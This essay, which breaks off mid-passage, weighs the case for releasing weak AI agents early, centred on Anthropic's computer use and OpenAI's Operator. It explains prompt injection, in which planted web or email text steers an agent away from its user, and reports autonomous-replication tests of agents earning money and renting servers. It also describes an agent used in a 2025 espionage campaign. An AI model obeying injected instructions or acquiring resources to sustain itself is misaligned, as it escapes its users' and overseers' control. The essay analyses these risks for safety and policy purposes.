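# The argument for releasing AI agents while models are still weak

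## What did Anthropic and OpenAI say when they released their first computer-using agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking, typing or running commands, as well as producing text. Some agents use the same screen, cursor and keyboard that a person would, an ability called computer use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released computer use to outside developers on 22 October 2024. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent that does errands in a web browser. Both companies warned that their agents made mistakes, and both said that releasing them early would help make agents safer.

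The argument for early release is that agents will become more capable whatever anyone does this year, and that a weak agent's mistakes do little harm. Companies should therefore release agents while models are weak, learn the risks from real use, and have safeguards working by the time models are strong.

The main objection is that people come to depend on an agent once it is released. Customers build habits and software around it, sign contracts that assume it, and get used to letting a program act unsupervised. Its maker gets used to the revenue. Meanwhile the models keep improving. By the time a mistake could do serious damage, unsupervised action is normal, and the people who would have to withdraw the agent have the most to lose by doing so. On this view, the low stakes at launch are part of the problem because they let the habit start. On the day of Anthropic's launch, Platformer's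 column *The AI agents have arrived* repeated an industry saying that the new agent was "as bad as this kind of software will ever be". People in the industry mean that as good news, but the expected improvement is also what worries critics. Supporters answer that the habit would form anyway, only later and around more dangerous models.

### How computer use works

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tried Anthropic's agent before the launch, described how it differed from a chatbot in an account that Platformer quoted. He asked the agent for a lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*, laid out in a spreadsheet and tied to the Common Core, the American school standards. He would have had to direct a chatbot through each step. While he did other things, the agent downloaded the book, searched the web for lesson plans, filled in a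 spreadsheet, looked up the standards and revised its draft. He saw no obvious errors. But when he had the agent play a computer game, one mistake led to many more and he had to step in. He decided that he would not be comfortable routinely delegating work to it.

A computer-using agent runs in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction. The model outputs an action, such as clicking at a given point, pressing a key or typing some text. The program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or given up, or until it reaches a step limit. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of decisions under incomplete information. At step $t$ the computer is in state $s_t$. The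 model receives an observation $o_t$, such as the instruction plus a screenshot, and outputs an action $a_t$, such as a click at the point 300 pixels across and 540 down. The action moves the computer to a new state $s_{t+1}$, which yields a new observation $o_{t+1}$.

A screenshot shows only part of what the computer holds, and the model sees nothing that happens between two screenshots. *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's post on the research behind the launch, compares this to a flipbook and notes that Claude can miss a notification that comes and goes between frames. Clicking also requires an exact position, so Anthropic had to train Claude to count pixels. It trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. OpenAI's *Computer-Using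 Agent* (2025) describes the same loop for the model inside Operator. Between each screenshot and the action, that model reasons in writing to keep track of what it has done and what remains.

An agent that works this way can, at least in principle, use any program with a screen. Until then, developers had built special tools for each task they wanted a model to do, and Anthropic said it could now make the model fit the tools people already have. The drawback is that a mistake changes something outside the conversation, such as when the agent places the wrong order or emails the wrong person.

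A prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that causes an agent to follow an outsider's instructions instead of the user's. Agents are vulnerable to this because everything on the screen is input to the model, along with the user's request, and the model may fail to tell which instructions are the user's. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the agent, gives the example of a malicious website or email that instructs the agent to do something the user does not want. Chatbots have the same weakness, but an agent with access to somebody's email account can act on the instruction.

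The two products differed in who ran the computer. In his launch-day notes, *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024), the developer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's customers supplied their own. They sent Claude screenshots of the machine it was to control, and they had to take many of the precautions themselves. Anthropic's guide *Computer use (beta)* advised them to isolate the agent on a virtual machine with few privileges and to keep it away from account logins. Operator used a browser that OpenAI hosted, so OpenAI could build its restrictions into the product.

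### Anthropic, October 2024

Anthropic launched computer use as a public beta, available to developers through its API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In the announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called the feature experimental, said it was releasing it early to get feedback from developers, and encouraged them to begin with low-risk tasks. The advice was sensible, since Claude made mistakes even while staff were recording demonstrations for the launch. In one, it stopped a long screen recording and the footage was lost. In another, it left a coding task and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

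OSWorld, a test built by Xie and colleagues, gives a better idea of how weak the agent was. Its 369 tasks are done on a computer running Ubuntu and involve ordinary software such as a browser, an email program, spreadsheets and an image editor. The researchers drew the tasks from forums, tutorials and their own experience. After each task, a script checks the machine to see whether the job is done, so any route to the goal counts. People completed about 72% of the tasks. The best model of April 2024 completed 12%, and no model exceeded 7% on tasks involving several applications.

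The new Claude scored 14.9%, nearly double the score of the next-best system that worked from screenshots alone. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical report on the model, Claude completed 54% of the operating system tasks, compared with 75% for people, and under 8% of the office tasks, compared with 72% for people. Claude had the test's standard limit of 15 steps per task. When Anthropic raised the limit to 50 steps and improved the prompt, Claude's overall score rose to 22%.

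Anthropic also considered whether computer use made Claude more dangerous. It assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which requires stricter safeguards as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. Its existing models, in which it saw no signs of catastrophic risk, were at ASL-2, while ASL-3 and ASL-4 are for models that present such risks. Anthropic concluded that Claude remained at ASL-2. It thought computer use made it easier for a model to apply its existing skills but added little to them. In its view, computer use would not help much with building a weapon if the model lacked the knowledge, and a would-be hacker who needed a model to operate the mouse probably lacked the expertise to be an extreme threat. Anthropic relied on software engineering tests to assess the risk of models acting autonomously, and it did not think visual computer use was a necessary step toward that risk.

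Anthropic argued that future models would need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and that computer use might make the risks of those models worse. It concluded that it was "likely better to introduce computer use now", while models needed only ASL-2 safeguards, so that the company could begin grappling with safety problems "before the stakes are too high". Anthropic compared this with adding computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous model, and did not discuss never adding it. Windows Central, in *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding*, quoted a less hedged version, in which Anthropic thought it "far better" to give computers to "today's more limited, relatively safer models" and develop the ability and its safeguards together.

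The ASL-2 finding is about catastrophes, but Anthropic said its chief concerns with computer use were present-day harms. Among the possible misuses its testers listed were creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting past age checks and abusive form filling. They judged none of these imminent. Still, a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can be good enough for a spammer. Sherwood News described Anthropic as defending the release of a tool before it fully understood how people could misuse it. That is a little unkind, but Anthropic would not have disputed much of it, since one purpose of the release was to learn how people might misuse the tool.

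### OpenAI, January 2025

OpenAI called Operator a research preview, which in practice means much the same as a beta. Only American subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan could use it, and the plan cost $200 a month, according to Axios in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you*. These subscribers were a small group, but they were consumers, and until then most agents had been available only to developers, as Platformer noted in *OpenAI launches its agent*.

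On OSWorld, OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% for its agent, against 72.4% for people and 22.0% for the best earlier system. The 22.0% matches Anthropic's result with 50 steps, and OpenAI found that its own agent's score rose with more steps. Progress was quick, but comparing 38.1% with Claude's headline 14.9% makes the gap between the two agents look larger than it was.

OpenAI also published results for a few everyday tasks, each attempted ten times. Operator made a shopping list in a to-do app all ten times. Its success at finding a suitable London concert hall on a booking site depended on how the request was worded. It succeeded eight times when the request spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters, but only three times when the request was vaguer.

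Like Anthropic, OpenAI checked for dangerous capabilities before release. Its Preparedness Framework is a policy for rating such capabilities and deciding what safeguards each rating requires. The version it applied to Operator covered persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each from low to critical, and could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. Operator rated medium on persuasion and low on everything else, the same as GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

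Some of those low ratings came from Operator's clumsiness with on-screen text. In the autonomy test, it registered with a cloud provider and started a rented AI server in 60% of attempts, but OpenAI observed that it almost always read long strings such as access keys off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and got characters wrong. In the biology test, it found the right page for a published genome all ten times but never reported the sequence correctly. A model that read the screen more accurately might well have done better on both tests, so the ratings are good evidence of what Operator could do in January 2025 but weak evidence about later models.

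OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it was "starting small" to keep the rollout safe. It planned to learn from users, improve the agent, and extend access to the cheaper Plus plan and to business customers once it was confident that Operator was safe and usable at scale. This matched what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using the lessons from each release to make the next one safer. In July 2025 it moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent.

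The system card contains a more specific reason for starting with a limited group. OpenAI had hired outside testers to attack Operator before the launch, but the agent was connected to the live internet and the testers had to avoid doing real harm, so some of them worked on mock websites and emails. OpenAI accepted that their findings might not capture the worst cases, and it wanted to watch a small number of real users closely before expanding access. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it predicted that after release Operator would meet new uses and make new kinds of errors, and that attackers would write new prompt injections.

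### Sequence and feedback

The two companies' reasons sound alike, and people tend to conflate them. Anthropic argued for starting before models are dangerous, a reason that applies only while models are weak. In October 2024 it described Claude's computer skills as nowhere near human level. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it said the model lagged behind "the most skilled humans", as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Says New AI Model Is Better at Using Computers* (2026). Skill with a computer is not the same as danger, but if clumsiness helped limit the harm from mistakes, it did so only for a short time.

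OpenAI's reason was to learn from limited use before widening access. In principle, this works for a strong model as well as a weak one, provided that few people have access at first and somebody is watching what happens. What the company learns must also affect whether it lets more people in. OpenAI said that it would expand access once it was confident, but it did not say in the announcement what finding would give it that confidence or make it pull back.

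The two arguments overlap somewhat, since Anthropic also wanted feedback from developers, and OpenAI would not have released a model that failed its ratings. But different evidence would count against each. Anthropic's argument would be much weaker if 2024 models could already do serious harm by using computers, or if the lessons from weak agents did not apply to strong ones. OpenAI's would be much weaker if it learned little from the preview, or widened access regardless of what it learned.

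Both companies released their agents partly for reasons other than safety. Anthropic expected computer use to open up a huge range of applications. According to Axios, OpenAI's Reiichiro Nakano described the research at the Operator demonstration as "removing one more bottleneck on our path toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Both companies would have had these reasons to launch even if the safety argument were bad, so their launches are weak evidence for it.

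They also seem to have disagreed about how early is too early. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024, updated January 2025) relayed a report that worries about prompt injection had delayed Operator. It added that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, had criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and had said that OpenAI would have got "tons of hate" for doing the same. OpenAI released Operator about two weeks after that update with several defences, but in the system card it still described resistance to prompt injection as an open research problem.

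## How does the argument for early release work, and what does it assume?

Supporters of early release usually combine Anthropic's reason, that mistakes cost less while models are weak, with OpenAI's, that a company learns from watching real users. Neither company has written out the combined argument step by step, but it needs six premises:

1. Sooner or later, companies will let strong models act as agents.
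2. Real use reveals risks that tests before release miss.
3. Mistakes made by weak models are cheap.
4. What companies learn from weak agents carries over to stronger ones.
5. Companies will act on what they learn.
6. Releasing weak agents does not itself make later agents more dangerous.

If all of these premises are true, companies should release agents while models are weak. But most of the premises could be only partly true. Half the lessons might carry over, or a company might act only on the lessons that are easiest to act on. The argument can still hold if the premises are somewhat weaker, and how much weaker they can be depends on the size of the harms.

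Critics have disputed nearly every premise. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Chaudhry doubted that mistakes do little harm, because a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supported releasing models in steps for the time being, but only if companies use the releases partly to work out when to stop. He also thought that a release affects other companies as well as teaching its maker something. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of money and attention into the whole field, and companies that get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready will influence what others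 do.

The weak form of the premise about real use is that some risks show up only once real people and attackers use an agent. Few people would dispute that, given the limits of OpenAI's own testing of Operator. The strong form is that real use is the only way to learn about the risks, so there is nothing to learn by waiting. The case for hurrying depends a good deal on the strong form, which is much harder to believe.

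### When to release, and not whether to

The argument assumes that strong agents are coming, a premise that is easy to overlook. Anthropic compares early release with waiting until models are far more dangerous, and almost any early release looks good by that comparison. But a company could also never release a general-purpose agent, or release one that can use only a few approved programs. Agents that nobody releases do very little harm, so early lessons would have little to prevent.

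The argument is therefore only about when to release agents. It gives no reason to release them at all, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks companies should never give a model access to a customer's email and bank account.

OpenAI had made a similar assumption about AI in general. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, so society and developers had to work out how to get it right. Someone can accept this and still object to agents, because a company can build a very capable model without letting it spend anyone's money.

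The premise is a good forecast, because agents are useful and other companies may release them even if one holds back. Some supporters add that delay is also dangerous. If companies keep improving the underlying models while holding agents back, the first agents released will be far more capable than anything people have had practice with.

Still, the companies making this forecast are among the few that decide whether it comes true. Even if the forecast is right about the industry, it does not determine what any one company should do or how much freedom its agents should have.

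### From "one shot" to "continuous" progress

OpenAI argued for learning through release well before it sold agents. In the 2023 essay, it said it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from each, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which the first attempt with a powerful system has to succeed because there will be no second. It also hoped a gradual transition would let people work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were relatively low. The following year, Anthropic made much the same argument for releasing one particular ability, computer use.

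In the essay, OpenAI said that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment might shift, for example if deployment empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans. It did not say how it would recognise that point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown a draft to a critic, who complained in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* that the passage was too vague to follow. The critic also doubted that releasing weak systems helps with "one shot" problems or smooths out the sharp changes still to come. A reader who commented on the post interpreted the passage more charitably, as a sign that OpenAI was ready to stop if things went wrong, and the wording supports either interpretation.

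Supporters can fairly reply that even if the world will one day have only one chance with some very powerful system, the people in charge of it would be better off having already encountered prompt injection, careless users and ordinary fraud. Early release could not give them a second chance, but it could leave them with fewer surprises. Those problems may not be the ones that would matter, and the critic plainly thought they were not.

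By early 2025 OpenAI had turned this into a more general theory. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. On the "discontinuous" view, AI goes suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, so the only way to prepare is to practise by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. On the "continuous" view, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and companies make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it used to hold the discontinuous view and now held the continuous one, under which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

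The change was less complete than it sounds, because the 2023 essay had already described the first AGI as a point along a continuum. But the role of gradual progress in the argument did change. In 2023 it was mostly something OpenAI wanted, and releasing systems in steps was a way to get it. In 2025 OpenAI treated it as a fact that made doing so safe. The later argument is more vulnerable, since it fails if progress turns out to be less smooth than OpenAI expected.

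OpenAI sensibly hedged this argument. It called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which is a fairly large concession on whether lessons carry over. It also accepted that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case OpenAI might release the model only to trusted users or in a constrained environment, or withhold it and release only the tools the model had developed.

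Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that releasing in steps works best when a company deploys very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI would always meet that condition, because some of its systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. Mowshowitz similarly described what he called phase changes, after which existing safeguards stop working or no longer match the threats. He feared that safeguards might fail just as failure became more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both.

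Trager's condition does help Anthropic in one respect. In 2024 people already had a fair idea of what Claude could do in a chat window, so adding computer use was one change to a familiar kind of model. Waiting for a much stronger model would have meant making two big changes at once, and it would have been harder to tell which had caused a problem. This is probably the best version of Anthropic's case, though it supports an early small-scale release at least as well as a launch to everybody.

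### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of the discontinuous view was GPT-2, a text-generating model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it was worried about misuse. In the 2025 post, it described this as treating a system with outsized caution relative to its apparent power.

People on both sides of the debate now cite OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to the 2019 paper on the release, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, staggering the releases allowed time for risk analyses, and findings from smaller models would inform decisions about larger ones.

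OpenAI used the time for research with partners. In August it reported a study by partners at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped pick the samples, as a propagandist would. Such results made OpenAI more cautious. It said it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

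In November OpenAI reported that readers rated the full GPT-2 model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference made the company more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the model.

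Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI at the time and later led its policy research, objected to the 2025 account of these events. According to Nolan, he said that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said the release had not depended on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly. He suspected that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would treat concerns as alarmist and keep shipping unless someone produced "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

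Brundage seems to be right about the history. The 2019 plan to learn from smaller models before releasing larger ones closely resembles the 2025 plan to learn from the current system before releasing the next. OpenAI had also named in advance the kinds of findings that could delay the final release, which is more than it did when it announced Operator.

His worry about the burden of proof is harder to settle. The same 2025 post says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that OpenAI aims to start on safeguards even when a risk is causing no harm and is far from deployment. This suggests that OpenAI did not mean to wait for overwhelming evidence.

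Defenders can also point out that caution has drawbacks and that the fears about GPT-2 did not come true. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it was achieving less and less. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a similar lesson. In remarks that Willison (2024) quoted, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He was mostly concerned with government power, which he described as a ratchet that is hard to turn back. Critics of early release say that agents, too, are hard to take back once released.

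None of this shows that the caution was a mistake when OpenAI chose it. Brundage conceded that releasing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but did not think it would have been responsible given what people knew then. Mowshowitz made the same point about hindsight. The absence of misuse is also hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody wanted to misuse GPT-2, or perhaps the staged release gave people time to prepare. OpenAI also admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

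OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the files needed to run the model, so it could not take back any stage of the release. Operator ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could switch it off. Mowshowitz thought that a company that keeps this kind of control can responsibly release much more aggressively. This counts in Operator's favour, as long as the company would actually be willing to switch it off.

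### Predictable progress can still be fast

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but was not written on behalf of the whole institute. It points out that progress can be "continuous", in the forecasters' sense of following the trend in past data, and still be very fast. OpenAI itself expected AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s. Being able to predict such a change does not make it safe.

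The argument for early release requires each new agent to be similar enough to the last one for the lessons from that agent to apply. It does not require slow progress. When progress is fast, a company can keep the changes between agents small by releasing more often, whereas holding agents back would make the next change bigger.

This answer deals with the size of the steps but not the time it takes to learn. Suppose a company needs a year to notice a problem, understand it and build a fix, and the length of task its agents can handle doubles every six months. The finished fix has to work on agents that handle tasks four times as long, or sixteen times as long if the length doubles every three months. The figures are invented, but releasing more often does not shorten the time it takes to learn, because users and attackers do not work any faster. So the MIRI author's objection is strongest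 against the premise that lessons carry over.

The MIRI author also objected to how OpenAI used uncertainty. OpenAI had said that it treats safety as a science and learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The author replied that scientists routinely use theories to make predictions, and that nobody is obliged to run an experiment that might kill everyone to find out whether it will. The author compared OpenAI's language to a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil one, which both stressed how much science did not yet know. In the author's view, a company that thinks its product might cause extinction has to show that it won't.

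Supporters of early agents can accept most of this objection, because it concerns building superintelligence. Releasing an agent that could not reliably find a London concert hall did not risk killing everyone, and people can learn what goes wrong with such an agent without committing to build something dangerous. But OpenAI presents iterative deployment as a way to handle every system up to AGI and beyond. If the method is safe only for early systems, someone has to specify at what point it stops being safe.

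### A worked example

The premises fit into a simple comparison. Early release pays, as far as harm is concerned, if

$$\text{share of later harm avoided} \times \text{later harm} > \text{harm now} + \text{harm added by entrenchment}$$

Entrenchment is growing dependence on a released agent, which makes the agent harder to withdraw or redesign. The comparison leaves out agents' benefits to their users, which would count in favour of release.

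Suppose that strong agents would otherwise cause 100 units of harm, and that lessons from a wide early release prevent 20 of them. The release causes 5 units of harm now and adds 10 through entrenchment, so it reduces total harm by 20 − 15 = 5 units. If only half the lessons carry over to strong agents, the release prevents 10 units and still causes 15, so it increases total harm by 5 units.

Suppose the company runs a limited trial instead. With fewer users, it learns less and avoids just 15% of the later harm. But it causes only 1 unit of harm now and adds 1 through entrenchment. The net gain is 13 units, or 5.5 if half the lessons carry over.

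| | Later harm avoided | Costs | Gain | Gain if half the lessons carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 20 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Limited trial | 15 | 2 | 13 | 5.5 |

All of these numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of whether Anthropic or OpenAI was right. They are useful only for seeing which quantities the answer depends on.

The argument depends partly on the share of harm that early release avoids, which is the product of several assumed fractions. If real use reveals half of the later risk, 80% of those lessons carry over to stronger models, and the company acts on half of the lessons that carry over, the share is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. That is a modest result given that all three guesses are fairly optimistic. The share should also exclude anything the company could have learned without a release, which makes it smaller.

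Comparing a wide release with a trial matters more than comparing it with doing nothing. In the example, expanding a trial to a wide release avoids another 5 units of later harm but causes another 13 units of harm. Supporters often defend a wide release by showing that it is better than waiting, but they would need to show that what is learned from the extra users justifies the extra harm.

The danger of later agents probably isn't enough on its own to favor a wide release over a trial. If later harm were 1,000 and the downsides of each option stayed the same, the wide release would gain 185 and the trial 148. But entrenchment probably does more damage when the entrenched agents are more dangerous. If it adds 10% of later harm after a wide release and 1% after a trial, the trial does better however high the stakes are. So someone who thinks future agents will be very dangerous has a reason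 to learn early, and just as much reason to worry about what an early release will make hard to undo.

### What economists' models add

Economists have studied similar choices more formally. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who decides how widely society should adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit $b$. With probability $\mu$ the technology is harmful, and each unit also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The planner can learn whether the technology is harmful only through use, and wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to show up before the second. The planner discounts second-period results by $\delta$.

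If the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b$$

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing in the second period if no harm has appeared. When $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$, a planner who ignored learning would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25%, while one who valued learning would adopt at anything up to about 39%. (The 39% follows from the expression above. Gans's draft prints the threshold with a minus sign where there should be a plus, apparently by mistake.) It can therefore make sense to adopt a technology with a negative expected result in the first period, in order to learn whether it is harmful.

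If the planner cannot reverse adoption, full adoption at the start is best only if the chance of harm is below about 15%. Above that, the planner should start smaller, or not start at all if the chance of harm is high enough. With the same numbers, the threshold is 39% if the planner can reverse adoption.

Gans contrasted this with the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), in which society learns about risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans called this "lab learning". In that model, it is best to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about how people learn, and the early-release argument is vulnerable on the same question. Gans also had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and his model keeps the damage per unit the same in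 both periods, whereas the case for releasing weak agents depends on the damage growing.

In practice people learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns in both ways. The firm can never scale back down, so going slowly keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives. The model also allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. The firm may care less than society does about the harm, or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo showed that a regulator who does not know what the firm knows gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

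Applied to agents, that supports something like the limited trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 paper on when businesses should adopt AI, reaches a similar conclusion from the customer's side. It favours a pilot when what the business learns will still apply to the next model, and waiting when little of it would.

OpenAI's launch of Operator to a small group of subscribers resembled a self-imposed speed limit. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator sets the limit because the firm has its own reasons to go faster.

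## Are weak agents low-stakes when very many people use them?

The premise that weak models make low-stakes mistakes can mean three things. It can mean that even the worst single run of the agent does only mild harm. It can mean that the total harm is small, even after adding up every user's minor losses. Or it can mean that failures are scattered and do not affect a great many users at once.

Whether mistakes are scattered matters because a company serves the same model to all its customers, so every customer's agent has the same faults. A thousand copies of one model may all misread the same web page on the same morning, whereas a thousand human assistants will make different mistakes.

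Before launch, Anthropic and OpenAI ran dangerous-capability tests that focused on the worst single outcome. An agent can pass these tests and still do a lot of harm in total, because small mistakes add up when many people use it.

### The mistakes OpenAI counted

OpenAI measured ordinary mistakes by running Operator's model, without safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected people to set, such as buying things and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have fixed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong item for a food delivery, twice stripped the labels from a batch of emails, and put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.

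Four of these would probably lead to a missed dinner, an awkward apology or an afternoon of sorting email. The medication reminder error could have been harmless or put someone in hospital, depending on the drug. A few errors like that could account for most of the harm an agent does, and 100 tasks are far too few to show how common they are.

OpenAI's main remedy was the confirmation prompt, which asks for the user's approval before the agent takes a consequential action such as sending an email. OpenAI said that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If so, the rate of serious errors would fall from five in 100 tasks to one in 200. An agent that carried out a million tasks a day would still make 5,000 serious errors a day, or about 1.8 million a year. Operator's first users probably ran far fewer than a million tasks a day, but that was because OpenAI gave so few people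 access, and the agent's ability had little effect on the number.

OpenAI's five errors in 100 tasks also give only a rough estimate of the true error rate. The 95% interval is about 1.6% to 11.3% by the standard exact method. After the 90% cut, that is about 1,600 to 11,300 serious errors a day.

The 90% is shakier than the 5%. Confirmations work only if the agent asks and the user then notices the mistake:

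$$\text{serious errors per day} = N \times r \times (1 - qa)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $r$ is the error rate before confirmations, $q$ is the share of mistakes for which the agent asks first, and $a$ is the share of those that the user catches. OpenAI measured something close to $q$. On 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, the model asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the times it should have. If it also asked before 92% of its mistakes, users would have to catch about 98% of those to cut errors by 90%. OpenAI did not explain in the system card how it arrived at the 90% figure.

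Attentive users might catch 98% of errors. But someone who has approved forty correct emails may not read the forty-first closely, and a wrong date on a reminder is easy to miss. If users caught only half the errors, confirmations would cut the risk by 46%.

| Serious-error rate before confirmations | Errors per million tasks if confirmations stop 90% | Errors per million tasks if users catch only half |
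|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (low end of the interval) | 1,600 | 8,900 |
| 5% (observed) | 5,000 | 27,000 |
| 11.3% (high end) | 11,300 | 61,000 |

The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse and prompt injection, which OpenAI tested separately, and it covers the tasks OpenAI expected rather than those people went on to choose. Supporters of early release object that people also email the wrong person and order the wrong dinner, so the errors that agents prevent should count in their favour. OpenAI did not report how often people make mistakes on the same 100 tasks, so the test can't show whether Operator increased or reduced the total number of errors.

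### One model, many users

Two of the five serious errors were the same error, the stripped email labels. Two cases are weak evidence, but we would expect such repeats if mistakes come from quirks of the model. The repeat also suggests that the interval above is too narrow, because the method used to calculate it treats every task as independent.

Independence makes a large difference at scale. If each of a million tasks has its own 0.5% chance of going seriously wrong, the standard deviation of the daily total is

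$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.995} \approx 71$$

so nearly every day brings between 4,850 and 5,150 errors. But 199 days with no errors and one day on which every task goes wrong would produce the same average. Banks, couriers and help desks can plan for 5,000 errors a day. They could not cope with a million in one day, when huge numbers of people would be trying to undo the same mistake. Real failures would fall somewhere between these extremes, and a test on 100 varied tasks gives hardly any idea where.

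One advantage of a shared model is that the company can fix a fault for everyone at once. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o model inside Operator with a version of o3, a newer model, and gave it extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. So the version that made 13 errors in 100 was in use for only four months. But a replacement can also introduce new mistakes for every user on the same day.

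### What Operator could not do

The evidence that the worst single outcome was limited comes mainly from two tests that OpenAI ran on Operator's model before adding safeguards. One tested whether an agent could help automate biological laboratory or design work by using outside services. Operator succeeded on 1% of those tasks.

The other covered autonomous replication, meaning whether an agent could get money and computers and keep itself running. Its three main tasks were earning money from an online service, renting an AI server, and running a language model. OpenAI ran each task ten times, with up to 400 steps per attempt. Operator often rented the server but never completed either of the other tasks. OpenAI's threshold required a score above 10% on all the main tasks, because it reasoned that a system acting on its own in the real world would need to be good at all of them.

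That reasoning is sound, since an agent that fails at a necessary step fails at the whole task. It is also the best support for the claim that no single run of Operator could end in catastrophe. Its weakness is that Operator might have failed because of how OpenAI prompted it. When OpenAI used more detailed prompts, success at one of the smaller steps rose from 0% to 90%. But the two main tasks that Operator had failed stayed at 0%, so a large hidden ability seems unlikely.

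OpenAI did not run new cybersecurity tests on Operator. It kept GPT-4o's low rating because it thought that using a screen could plausibly affect only the biology and replication results. That may have been right for Operator, but within the year attackers were using another company's agent to break into organisations around the world.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which mostly runs commands instead of clicking through a screen. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and traced it to a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical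 manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases and took private data.

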